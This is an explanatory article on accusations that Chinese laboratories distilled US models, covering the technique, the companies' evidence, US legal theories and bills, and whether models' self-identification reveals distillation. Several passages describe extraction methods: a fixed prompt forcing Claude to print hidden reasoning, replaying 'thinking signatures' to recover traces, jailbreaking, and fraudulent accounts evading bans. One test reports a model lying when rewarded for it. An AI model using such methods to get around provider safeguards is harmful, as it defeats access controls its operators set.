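# Is training on the outputs of US AI models theft? The legal and technical arguments

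## What distillation is and what Chinese laboratories are accused of

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Since January 2025, the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission, in great volume and through disguised accounts. Some US officials and commentators call this theft. China's government calls it normal industry practice.

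### Two kinds of distillation

Developers train large language models in several stages. In pre-training, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This gives it most of its knowledge but doesn't yet make it a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on chosen prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. Developers use distilled data mostly in SFT, because prompts paired with a strong model's answers are already an SFT dataset. A teacher model can also grade attempts or supply new tasks in RL.

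The original method is narrower than what people now mean by the word. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, three researchers at Google, described it in 2015 in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, with image and speech recognition in mind. A network of this kind computes a probability for every possible answer, and they trained the student to match the whole set of probabilities. Applied to a language model, the student minimises, at each position in the text,

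$$L = -\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x)\,\log p_S(v \mid x)$$

where x is the text so far, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to that token. Much of the information sits in the answers the teacher ranks below the top. If it gives a blurry photograph a 70% chance of showing a dog, 25% a wolf and almost nothing for a teapot, the student picks up something about dogs and wolves that the bare label "dog" leaves out.

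Nobody can do this properly through an API, the paid interface through which a program sends prompts to a model and receives its answers. For each token of its answer, the model computes a probability distribution over many thousands of candidates, but the customer sees only the one selected (some interfaces have also shown probabilities for a handful of the leading candidates). Developers instead save the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes this as a form of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. In the formula above, the sum shrinks to a single term, the one for the token the teacher produced. Each answer is one draw from the teacher's distribution. Averaged over enough draws, the two objectives are equivalent, which is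 why training on text works, but it takes many more answers to convey the same information.

Neither method copies the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that stealing the model itself means obtaining a file that is probably several terabytes, which distillation can't supply. Distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a different model. This student model keeps its own design, pre-training and weights.

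### How common the practice is

Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics commonly distil commercial models in their research, as Toner told the committee, and most people in the field accept this so long as the researchers aren't building a commercial rival. The best-known academic case is Alpaca, which a Stanford group released in March 2023. The group fine-tuned LLaMA, a small open model from Meta, on 52,000 examples that it had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for less than $500. *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) mentions DeepSeek's published account of distilling its own R1 model into smaller ones built on other developers' open systems.

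Distilling a competitor's model is more delicate because most US companies' terms of service forbid it. Academics and open-model builders in the United States worried a lot about those terms in 2022 and 2023. According to Interconnects, the worry faded during 2024, and no company acted against any of the smaller builders.

The large companies also distill one another's models, at least to some degree. When Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, he admitted under questioning that his own company, xAI, had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, Semafor reported. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, quotes him adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." The admission is awkward because xAI is also an accuser. In written testimony to the House of Representatives' committee on China in April 2026, Mahmood listed it with Google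 and Anthropic among the companies that had complained of Chinese distillation attacks.

### The accusations

DeepSeek was the first Chinese laboratory to be accused. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, had raised suspicions because it sometimes called itself ChatGPT, and R1 followed in January 2025. The Decoder reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security team had noticed accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had blocked them. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* quoted a more guarded statement, in which OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models."

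A year later, OpenAI dropped its hedging. In a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party routers, which pass requests along and mask their origin. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs automatically, and it pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers.

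Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one prompt and the model's reply. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

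MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek's share was far smaller, at 150,000 exchanges, but its prompts were targeted. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, or to grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in RL. Others asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, presumably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored subjects.

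Anthropic also accused Alibaba, whose laboratory makes the Qwen models, in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It alleged that operators linked to Qwen had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

The fullest disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which names seven laboratories. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. That count covers May to July and overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together.

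| Laboratory | Anthropic's disclosure | Period of the count | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | not stated | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | not stated | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
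| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | September 2026 | not stated | no count |

The rows are hard to rank because they cover such different lengths of time. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges were about eighty times its total February count. They took place within two weeks, a daily rate more than three times Moonshot's average from May to July.

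Much of this traffic was meant to extract Claude's reasoning traces, the intermediate working a model writes before its answer. These traces are more useful for training a student model than the answers alone, and US companies now mostly hide them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning in the visible reply, then used the transcripts as SFT data for three generations of Qwen. Moonshot and DeepSeek instead exploited the "thinking signature", a reference that Claude's API returns in place of the raw trace so that the system can look the trace up later in the conversation. They saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

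According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed the replies to users who believed they were talking to Kimi. It kept at least some of the replies for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude to generate data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured. Exchanges therefore don't correspond one-to-one with training examples, and the totals probably overstate how much distinct material reached the student models.

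SenseTime's case differs from the others because part of its data consisted of Claude transcripts bought from vendors, who had logged the conversations of people using Claude through intermediaries. SenseTime needed no false account of its own to get those transcripts, which matters to anyone who thinks the wrong lies in how a laboratory gains access to the model.

OpenAI added an accusation against Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

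### The evidence and the Chinese replies

Nearly all of this rests on account records that the accusers hold. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, "in some cases" with corroboration from other companies. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic published totals and descriptions of method but not the logs, so outsiders can't recount the exchanges or check who sent them. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories, and it uses the findings to argue for keeping export controls on advanced chips.

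The records are still hard to dismiss, because several rival companies describe much the same conduct, and in September three US agencies named six Chinese firms in their own advisory. The evidence is weaker on how the answers were used. A provider's logs contain the prompts and the model's answers, but whether those answers went into a training run in China is usually inferred from the form of the prompts or the timing of a release. A few cases require little inference. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor the training runs.

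The companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the six in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a ministry spokesperson called the charges groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said that calling it an attack was a double standard, and that China would retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The reply both denies the charges and defends distillation in general, but that defense doesn't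 address the charge about false accounts.

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, made a similar case in June, before Anthropic named SenseTime. Quoted by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, he accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) points to some borrowing in the other direction, by prominent US developers whose products run on Chinese open models. But the makers of those models released them for others to build on.

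### Theft, unlawful access or ordinary practice

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, regards distillation as theft. In a statement carried by the Taipei Times, he called it part of the Chinese Communist Party's playbook of "steal, copy, and kill". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, takes the same view in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

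Sokhansanj argues that collecting a model's answers is not stealing the model, and that any lawbreaking lies in using false identities and getting around companies' blocks. According to Toner, the three US companies themselves judged the conduct a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Anthropic similarly defines "illicit distillation" by its secrecy, scale and lack of authorisation, though the same document also refers to "stolen transcripts".

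China's Commerce Ministry and Tian say that distillation is ordinary practice and that the complaint is a way to hinder competitors. Interconnects partly agrees. It argues that once a company sells API access to its best model, others will train on the outputs, but it also thinks Anthropic's concern is fair.

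## Whether the law treats it as theft, and the objection about scraped data

US federal law has a crime called theft of trade secrets. The other claims a company might bring over distillation have different names. Breaking the terms of service is breach of contract, copying protected text is copyright infringement, and entering a computer system without permission is unauthorised access. Whether distillation is legally theft therefore depends largely on trade secret law, though companies may have stronger claims in other areas of law.

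### Contract

OpenAI's terms of service bar customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's contain a similar ban. But AI companies generally don't claim to own the outputs, and several assign whatever rights they have in them to the customer. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that this may make the bans hard to enforce.

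Much of their argument depends on copyright preemption, the rule that stops individual states from creating their own equivalents of copyright. Contract law is state law, so if nobody holds a copyright in a model's answer, a contract that forbids people to copy it looks a lot like a private copyright, and some federal courts won't enforce it. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit did enforce a licence restricting the use of a telephone database, although it assumed that copyright didn't cover the listings. But in 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a contract claim against Google. Genius, a website that publishes transcriptions of song lyrics it doesn't own, had sued Google for copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms.

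Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use, because antitrust law and other public policy doctrines give judges more grounds to refuse enforcement. They also point out that terms bind only the people who accept them. If a customer posts an answer online, a competitor who finds it there has not agreed to those terms. SenseTime, which according to Anthropic bought some of its Claude transcripts from vendors, could make this argument about those transcripts.

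A laboratory that opened accounts itself can't. Preemption is also a weaker defence against claims that the laboratories broke some of the other promises Anthropic cites, such as not to use the service from China or not to register under a false name, because those promises have little to do with copying. It is less clear what a court would award for breaking them, since many of the account holders presumably paid for the answers they received.

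As of December 2024, no model maker had gone to court to enforce terms of this kind. Henderson and Lemley found only account suspensions, and they doubted that companies of this size were avoiding lawsuits because of the cost. There is no sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has sued anyone over distillation since then.

### Copyright and patents

Copyright protects the work of human authors. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that AI-generated material qualifies only where a person has determined enough of its expression, and that writing a prompt doesn't normally meet that standard. Most answers from Claude or GPT therefore probably have no copyright owner. Copyright might cover the companies' software, but distillation doesn't copy it.

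*License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, considers whether Anthropic could instead claim copyright in its training data as a compilation. The law protects a compilation only for creative selection and arrangement, and scraping whatever is available probably involves neither. The model's answers also don't reveal which works Anthropic chose or how it arranged them. Patent law is no better a basis for a claim, since distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and Sokhansanj notes that the companies haven't claimed that it infringes any patents.

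### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To win under the main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must also show that someone wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it. In a distillation case, that would normally mean acquiring it by "improper means". Misrepresentation counts as improper, but reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) does not. The company would argue that opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation, and the laboratory would argue that it only studied a product on sale.

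A trade secret claim requires secrecy, which is hard for the company to show because it sells ordinary answers to anyone with an account. Compulife v. Newman, an Eleventh Circuit case, shows how a company might overcome this. Compulife kept a private database of life insurance rates and let the public look up individual quotes drawn from it. Its competitors used a program to collect tens of millions of quotes. In 2020 the court ruled that this could still be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because a competitor that took enough quotes might acquire a protected part of the database, and collecting them by bot might be improper. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated the trade secret.

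Anthropic's allegations of false accounts and millions of exchanges look rather similar to the Compulife case. Sokhansanj thinks the precedent doesn't extend to them, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. The point about the database is stronger, because Compulife's quotes were the contents of the secret, so anyone with enough of them had the database. A model's answers aren't stored inside it in this way, and a laboratory that collects 100 million of them still doesn't have any of the model's weights. A company would have to define the secret as something else, such as the model's method of reasoning, and then show that the answers disclosed it.

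A trade secret claim would be much easier to make over hidden reasoning traces. The company withholds them on purpose, which helps to show that they are secret and that it took reasonable steps to protect them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since added further safeguards. The traces are also valuable as training data. A laboratory that gets past a barrier to reach them has a weaker argument that it was studying an ordinary product.

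Sokhansanj accepted in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain "full nonpublic reasoning chains", but he said there was no evidence of this. Two months later there were at least detailed allegations. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) listed the extraction of reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics, and Anthropic's September disclosure accused Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek of it.

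If those allegations are right, his July conclusion that a trade secret claim was "very unlikely" to succeed needs revising, at least for the laboratories involved. The claim looks strongest where a laboratory recovered text that the company had withheld. It is weaker where the model wrote out its reasoning in an ordinary reply, since that is closer to what any customer might request. A judge might also doubt that a single trace about a routine coding problem has any value as a secret, so the company would probably have to rely on the large number of traces taken, as Compulife did with its quotes.

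### Unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on an AI model's answers has broken the provider's terms but usually hasn't committed computer fraud.

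False credentials can change the result. In United States v. Cuomo, as Sokhansanj describes it, the defendants entered other people's details to get through the authentication step on a public state website, then extracted protected records. The Second Circuit affirmed their convictions. A laboratory that logs in with someone else's credentials is in much the same position. It is less clear how the law would treat a laboratory that opens a new account under an invented name, because the company issued that login, though it was deceived.

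The company has a stronger legal case once it has cut a laboratory off. Sokhansanj thinks a laboratory that then returns through false accounts or proxies could face both civil and criminal liability. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

### The case for the word "theft"

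The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes him as saying that the campaigns used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) "to expose proprietary information". In that passage he wrote of extracting capabilities and exploiting American expertise, but did not call this theft. He has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

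PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the main bill on the subject, called the practice "theft of US intellectual property". The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google has used almost the same words about attempts to clone Gemini. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China wrote in a joint report that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap.

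Just Security gives the fullest argument for this language. American laboratories spend billions on training and recover the money by selling access, which works only if they can keep the resulting capabilities to themselves. A competitor that extracts those capabilities by deceit and then gives its own model away gets the benefit without the cost and undercuts the company that paid. On this view, it matters little that the competitor never took the weights, because the company was selling the model's abilities.

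That is a good argument that the company has been wronged, but it doesn't identify any property that was stolen under US law. Just Security concedes this when it discusses remedies, calling the trade secret status of extracted outputs a "novel question" and saying that the CFAA may be a more direct fit. It recommends starting instead with the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. Officials can add a laboratory if they have reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, without showing that it stole anything. Zhou reports that Commerce hadn't listed any company over distillation by October 2026. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for other reasons.

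Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation theft because of the possible legal consequences. If breaking a company's terms is theft, the company decides what counts as theft and can change the definition by rewriting its terms. If a model's answers are property, the company controls what other people do with text that no person wrote. He also worries that treating distillation as trade secret theft in national security cases would carry over into ordinary lawsuits between American companies. He would rather target false accounts and the evasion of bans, which existing law partly covers. But some distillation involves no deceit, and a company that wanted to stop it could then rely only on its contract.

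### The bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) uses the word "theft" in its title. Sponsors introduced the bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that it would cost about $35 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money. The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging its passage.

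In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aim but recommends changing its text. It considers the CFAA and the Defend Trade Secrets Act probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports two criticisms of the bill. The first is that its definition relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that vary and change often. The second is that the standard of evidence for the public list is so low that the government might simply repeat AI companies' claims. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which is close to Sokhansanj's position.

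Two other bills do not address ownership. One would let AI companies share more information about attacks (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). The other, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing them. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

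### The objection about scraped data

Many people mocked OpenAI when it complained about DeepSeek in January 2025. Jason Koebler, a journalist at the technology site 404 Media, wrote that OpenAI was furious that DeepSeek might have stolen data OpenAI had itself stolen from everyone else. After Anthropic's first disclosure in February 2026, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

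People who sue the American companies also use the word "theft". In December 2025, a group of writers accused six of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, of a "deliberate act of theft" for training on pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work* reports that newspaper publishers have alleged "systematic and willful theft" of their articles by OpenAI and Microsoft.

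In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) extends the charge to the US government. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Eight days later, the agencies issued their advisory condemning Chinese distillation.

A company that took other people's work without asking can still be a victim of fraud, even if all this shows hypocrisy. A more serious version of the objection is that the two practices are legally the same. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, argues that the better AI developers defend their own training as fair use, the more they weaken their position against distillation. This is right about copyright, and the distiller may even have the better case. American companies need a fair use defence because they copied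 books and articles that belonged to people, while a laboratory that copies Claude's answers may not need one, because probably nobody owns them. But fair use isn't a defence to breach of contract or computer fraud, which are the American companies' strongest claims.

Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by book authors, shows how a court can separate the use of material from the way a company got it. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use. Lee (2025), in testimony to the Senate the following month, agreed with him that the training's purpose was highly transformative. But Alsup didn't excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A court that took the same approach to distillation would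 allow a laboratory to train on a model's answers and still hold it liable for getting them through false accounts.

Thomson Reuters v. Ross seems at first to help the American companies. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters' editors. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the ruling the first US appellate decision on AI training and fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

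A laboratory that trains on Claude to compete with it is doing something comparable to what Ross did. But the headnotes were copyrighted because people wrote them, and most of Claude's answers have no such protection. The decision is more of a threat to American AI companies as defendants, as Madigan (2026) says in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. It is uncertain whether the decision extends to generative AI, since Ross's tool wasn't generative. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to find the headnotes protected.

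The usual reply to the objection is that reading public web pages differs from opening accounts under false names. Anthropic bases its complaint on this distinction. It accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of its regional limits. The distinction has some legal support. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping pages open to anyone probably doesn't violate the CFAA. Just Security adds that an author can sue an American AI company in an American court, whereas US judgments and indictments are hard to enforce against people in China.

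The reply doesn't cover everything the American companies did. Pirated libraries aren't ordinary public web pages, and Just Security concedes that much of the scraping may have broken the terms of the sites involved. If OpenAI's terms bind DeepSeek, OpenAI needs to explain why a newspaper's terms didn't bind OpenAI. The best available explanation, though narrow, is that courts enforce terms much more readily when someone has clicked to accept them. A person who opens an account usually has to do that, while a program that collects public pages usually accepts nothing.

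## Whether a model's behaviour shows what it was trained on

Account records don't show what a laboratory did with the answers it collected, so outsiders have looked for signs of distillation in the Chinese models themselves. Some of these models give the name of an American model when asked what they are, and some write in a similar style to one.

### The model that called itself ChatGPT

Within days of DeepSeek V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* reported that V3, when pressed, answered that it was a version of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Asked about DeepSeek's API, it gave instructions for using OpenAI's. According to Neowin, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer found that V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight answers and gave its correct name in the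 other three.

A language model can't look up what it is. When someone asks its name, it produces a likely answer. Developers usually make the right answer likely through fine-tuning or a system prompt (the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation). If they don't, or do it badly, the answer depends on what was common in the training data.

The explanation for "ChatGPT" that raises suspicion is distillation. A developer who fine-tunes a model on ChatGPT's answers without removing those that give its name will train the model to give the same name. A second possibility is contamination, the unplanned presence of other models' outputs in training data gathered from the web. People had been posting ChatGPT's replies online for two years by then. The model could also have produced the name without training on any of ChatGPT's answers, because news stories and forum posts mention ChatGPT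 so often that it is a likely way to finish the sentence "I am an AI assistant called".

DeepSeek's own explanation is contamination. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, it wrote that some of the web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It said it hadn't included such text on purpose. This is plausible, although nobody outside the company can check it without the data. The explanation also covers only pre-training, while developers use distilled data mostly in fine-tuning.

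### How often models give the wrong name

Models misname themselves quite often, so V3's answers are not strong evidence of distillation. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, stopping when a model gave a confused answer. Seven of the 27 did. The study counted several kinds of mistake, including false descriptions of a model's abilities, but the most common was naming the wrong developer. It also collected earlier cases that distillation is unlikely to explain, such as Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's model Wenxin.

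Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. They based this on how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occurred in the answers of each confused model and of the model it was confused with. These two sets of frequencies were far apart, while those for versions of the same model were close.

That is reasonable evidence that the confused models weren't another company's model under a new name. But it can't rule out that a developer trained them on the other model's outputs, because a model trained this way has its own architecture and pre-training and may use nouns and verbs at a different rate from the model it learned from. The measure was also unstable, since some pairs of models looked similar on one set of questions and different on another. Finally, Li and colleagues assumed that developers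 were acting in good faith, which is the point in dispute.

A larger test in 2026 gave 102 models 32 prompts in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. It repeated some prompts, making 56 calls per model. At least 36 models identified themselves by another model's name or maker at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 39% and the original DeepSeek V3 in 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the mistake only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another, but few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek.

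An invented example shows why these rates matter. Suppose developers deliberately trained 20 of 100 models on ChatGPT's answers, and 15 of those 20 sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. If only 4 of the other 80 do the same, then 15 of the 19 models that give the false name are distilled, or 79%. If 30 of the other 80 do, which is close to the rate in the sweep, the share falls to 15 of 45, or 33%. The false name still raises the probability of distillation from 20% to 33%, but most of the models that give it are not distilled. The true rate among undistilled models is probably lower than the sweep's, because the sweep counted every wrong name and some of its models may well have been distilled.

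Some evidence suggests that models' confusion about their identity often starts in pre-training. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves, and compared base models, which have had only pre-training, with the fine-tuned versions people normally use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.211 for naming itself as another model, and the fine-tuned version scored zero. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 0.288 and 0.082. Lee and colleagues interpret the difference as a higher degree of distillation in base models. Contamination or guessing seems at least as good an explanation, since a base model hasn't yet been fine-tuned.

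The same figures show how easily fine-tuning can remove a false name. In 2023 the Chinese company iFlytek faced accusations that its Spark model was really ChatGPT, after Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. When Li and colleagues tested Spark a year later, it gave its own name every time. A laboratory could use fine-tuning in the same way to hide that it had distilled a rival's model, so a correct name is not evidence that a model wasn't distilled.

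### Whether "I'm Claude" is different

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, links more recent cases of models answering "I'm Claude" to fine-tuning on Claude's text. The explanation that the model is guessing is certainly weaker here than it was for V3, because "ChatGPT", unlike "Claude", was for years the obvious name for a chatbot. But the web now also contains a great deal of text by and about Claude.

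An experiment in July 2026 tested whether models that call themselves Claude had learned anything more than the name. It covered seven models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which users had reported calling themselves Claude. The researchers added one line to the system prompt, such as "You are Claude", and measured how else each model's behaviour changed. A model that had learned Claude as a distinct character should behave more like Claude when given this line.

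GLM's behaviour changed when it was told that it was Claude. The share of uncensored answers it gave to questions on subjects that are sensitive in China rose from 17% with no assigned identity to 85% as Claude. In scenarios that offered a reward for lying, it lied 63–69% of the time without a prompt and 22% of the time as Claude. Most of this change had little to do with Claude in particular. Telling GLM that a Western laboratory had made it raised the uncensored share to between 62% and 81%, and giving it any assistant's identity reduced the lying to 20–40%.

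The evidence from style was more specific. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies. GLM did so in 12% of its replies normally and in 42% when answering as Claude. When answering as Claude, it also used "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, compared with 1% for the real Claude. GLM seems to have reproduced a stereotype of Claude, which it could have learned from Claude's outputs or from other text that imitates or describes them.

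The prompt barely changed Kimi K3. Its honesty scores were close to Claude's with or without the prompt, but they were also close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it used few of Claude's characteristic phrases. Yet Kimi had called itself Claude in four of ten answers on 17 July, while GLM, which could imitate Claude, had given its own name in all ten. Three days later Kimi had stopped calling itself Claude, presumably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

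A name that seems false may sometimes be correct, as it would be for any Kimi customers whose requests Moonshot passed to Claude. Resellers can also advertise one model and supply a cheaper one. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied ways to detect this and found that asking the model its name was "useless in either direction". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, nearly two years after V3 had first done so. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute gave the name of the model it replaced.

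### Style as evidence

Stylometry, the attribution of text to an author by statistical features of its style, doesn't depend on a model's descriptions of itself. In 2025, researchers trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A classifier was still right 88.9% of the time after the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of every answer, which suggests that much of the information is in the choice of words.

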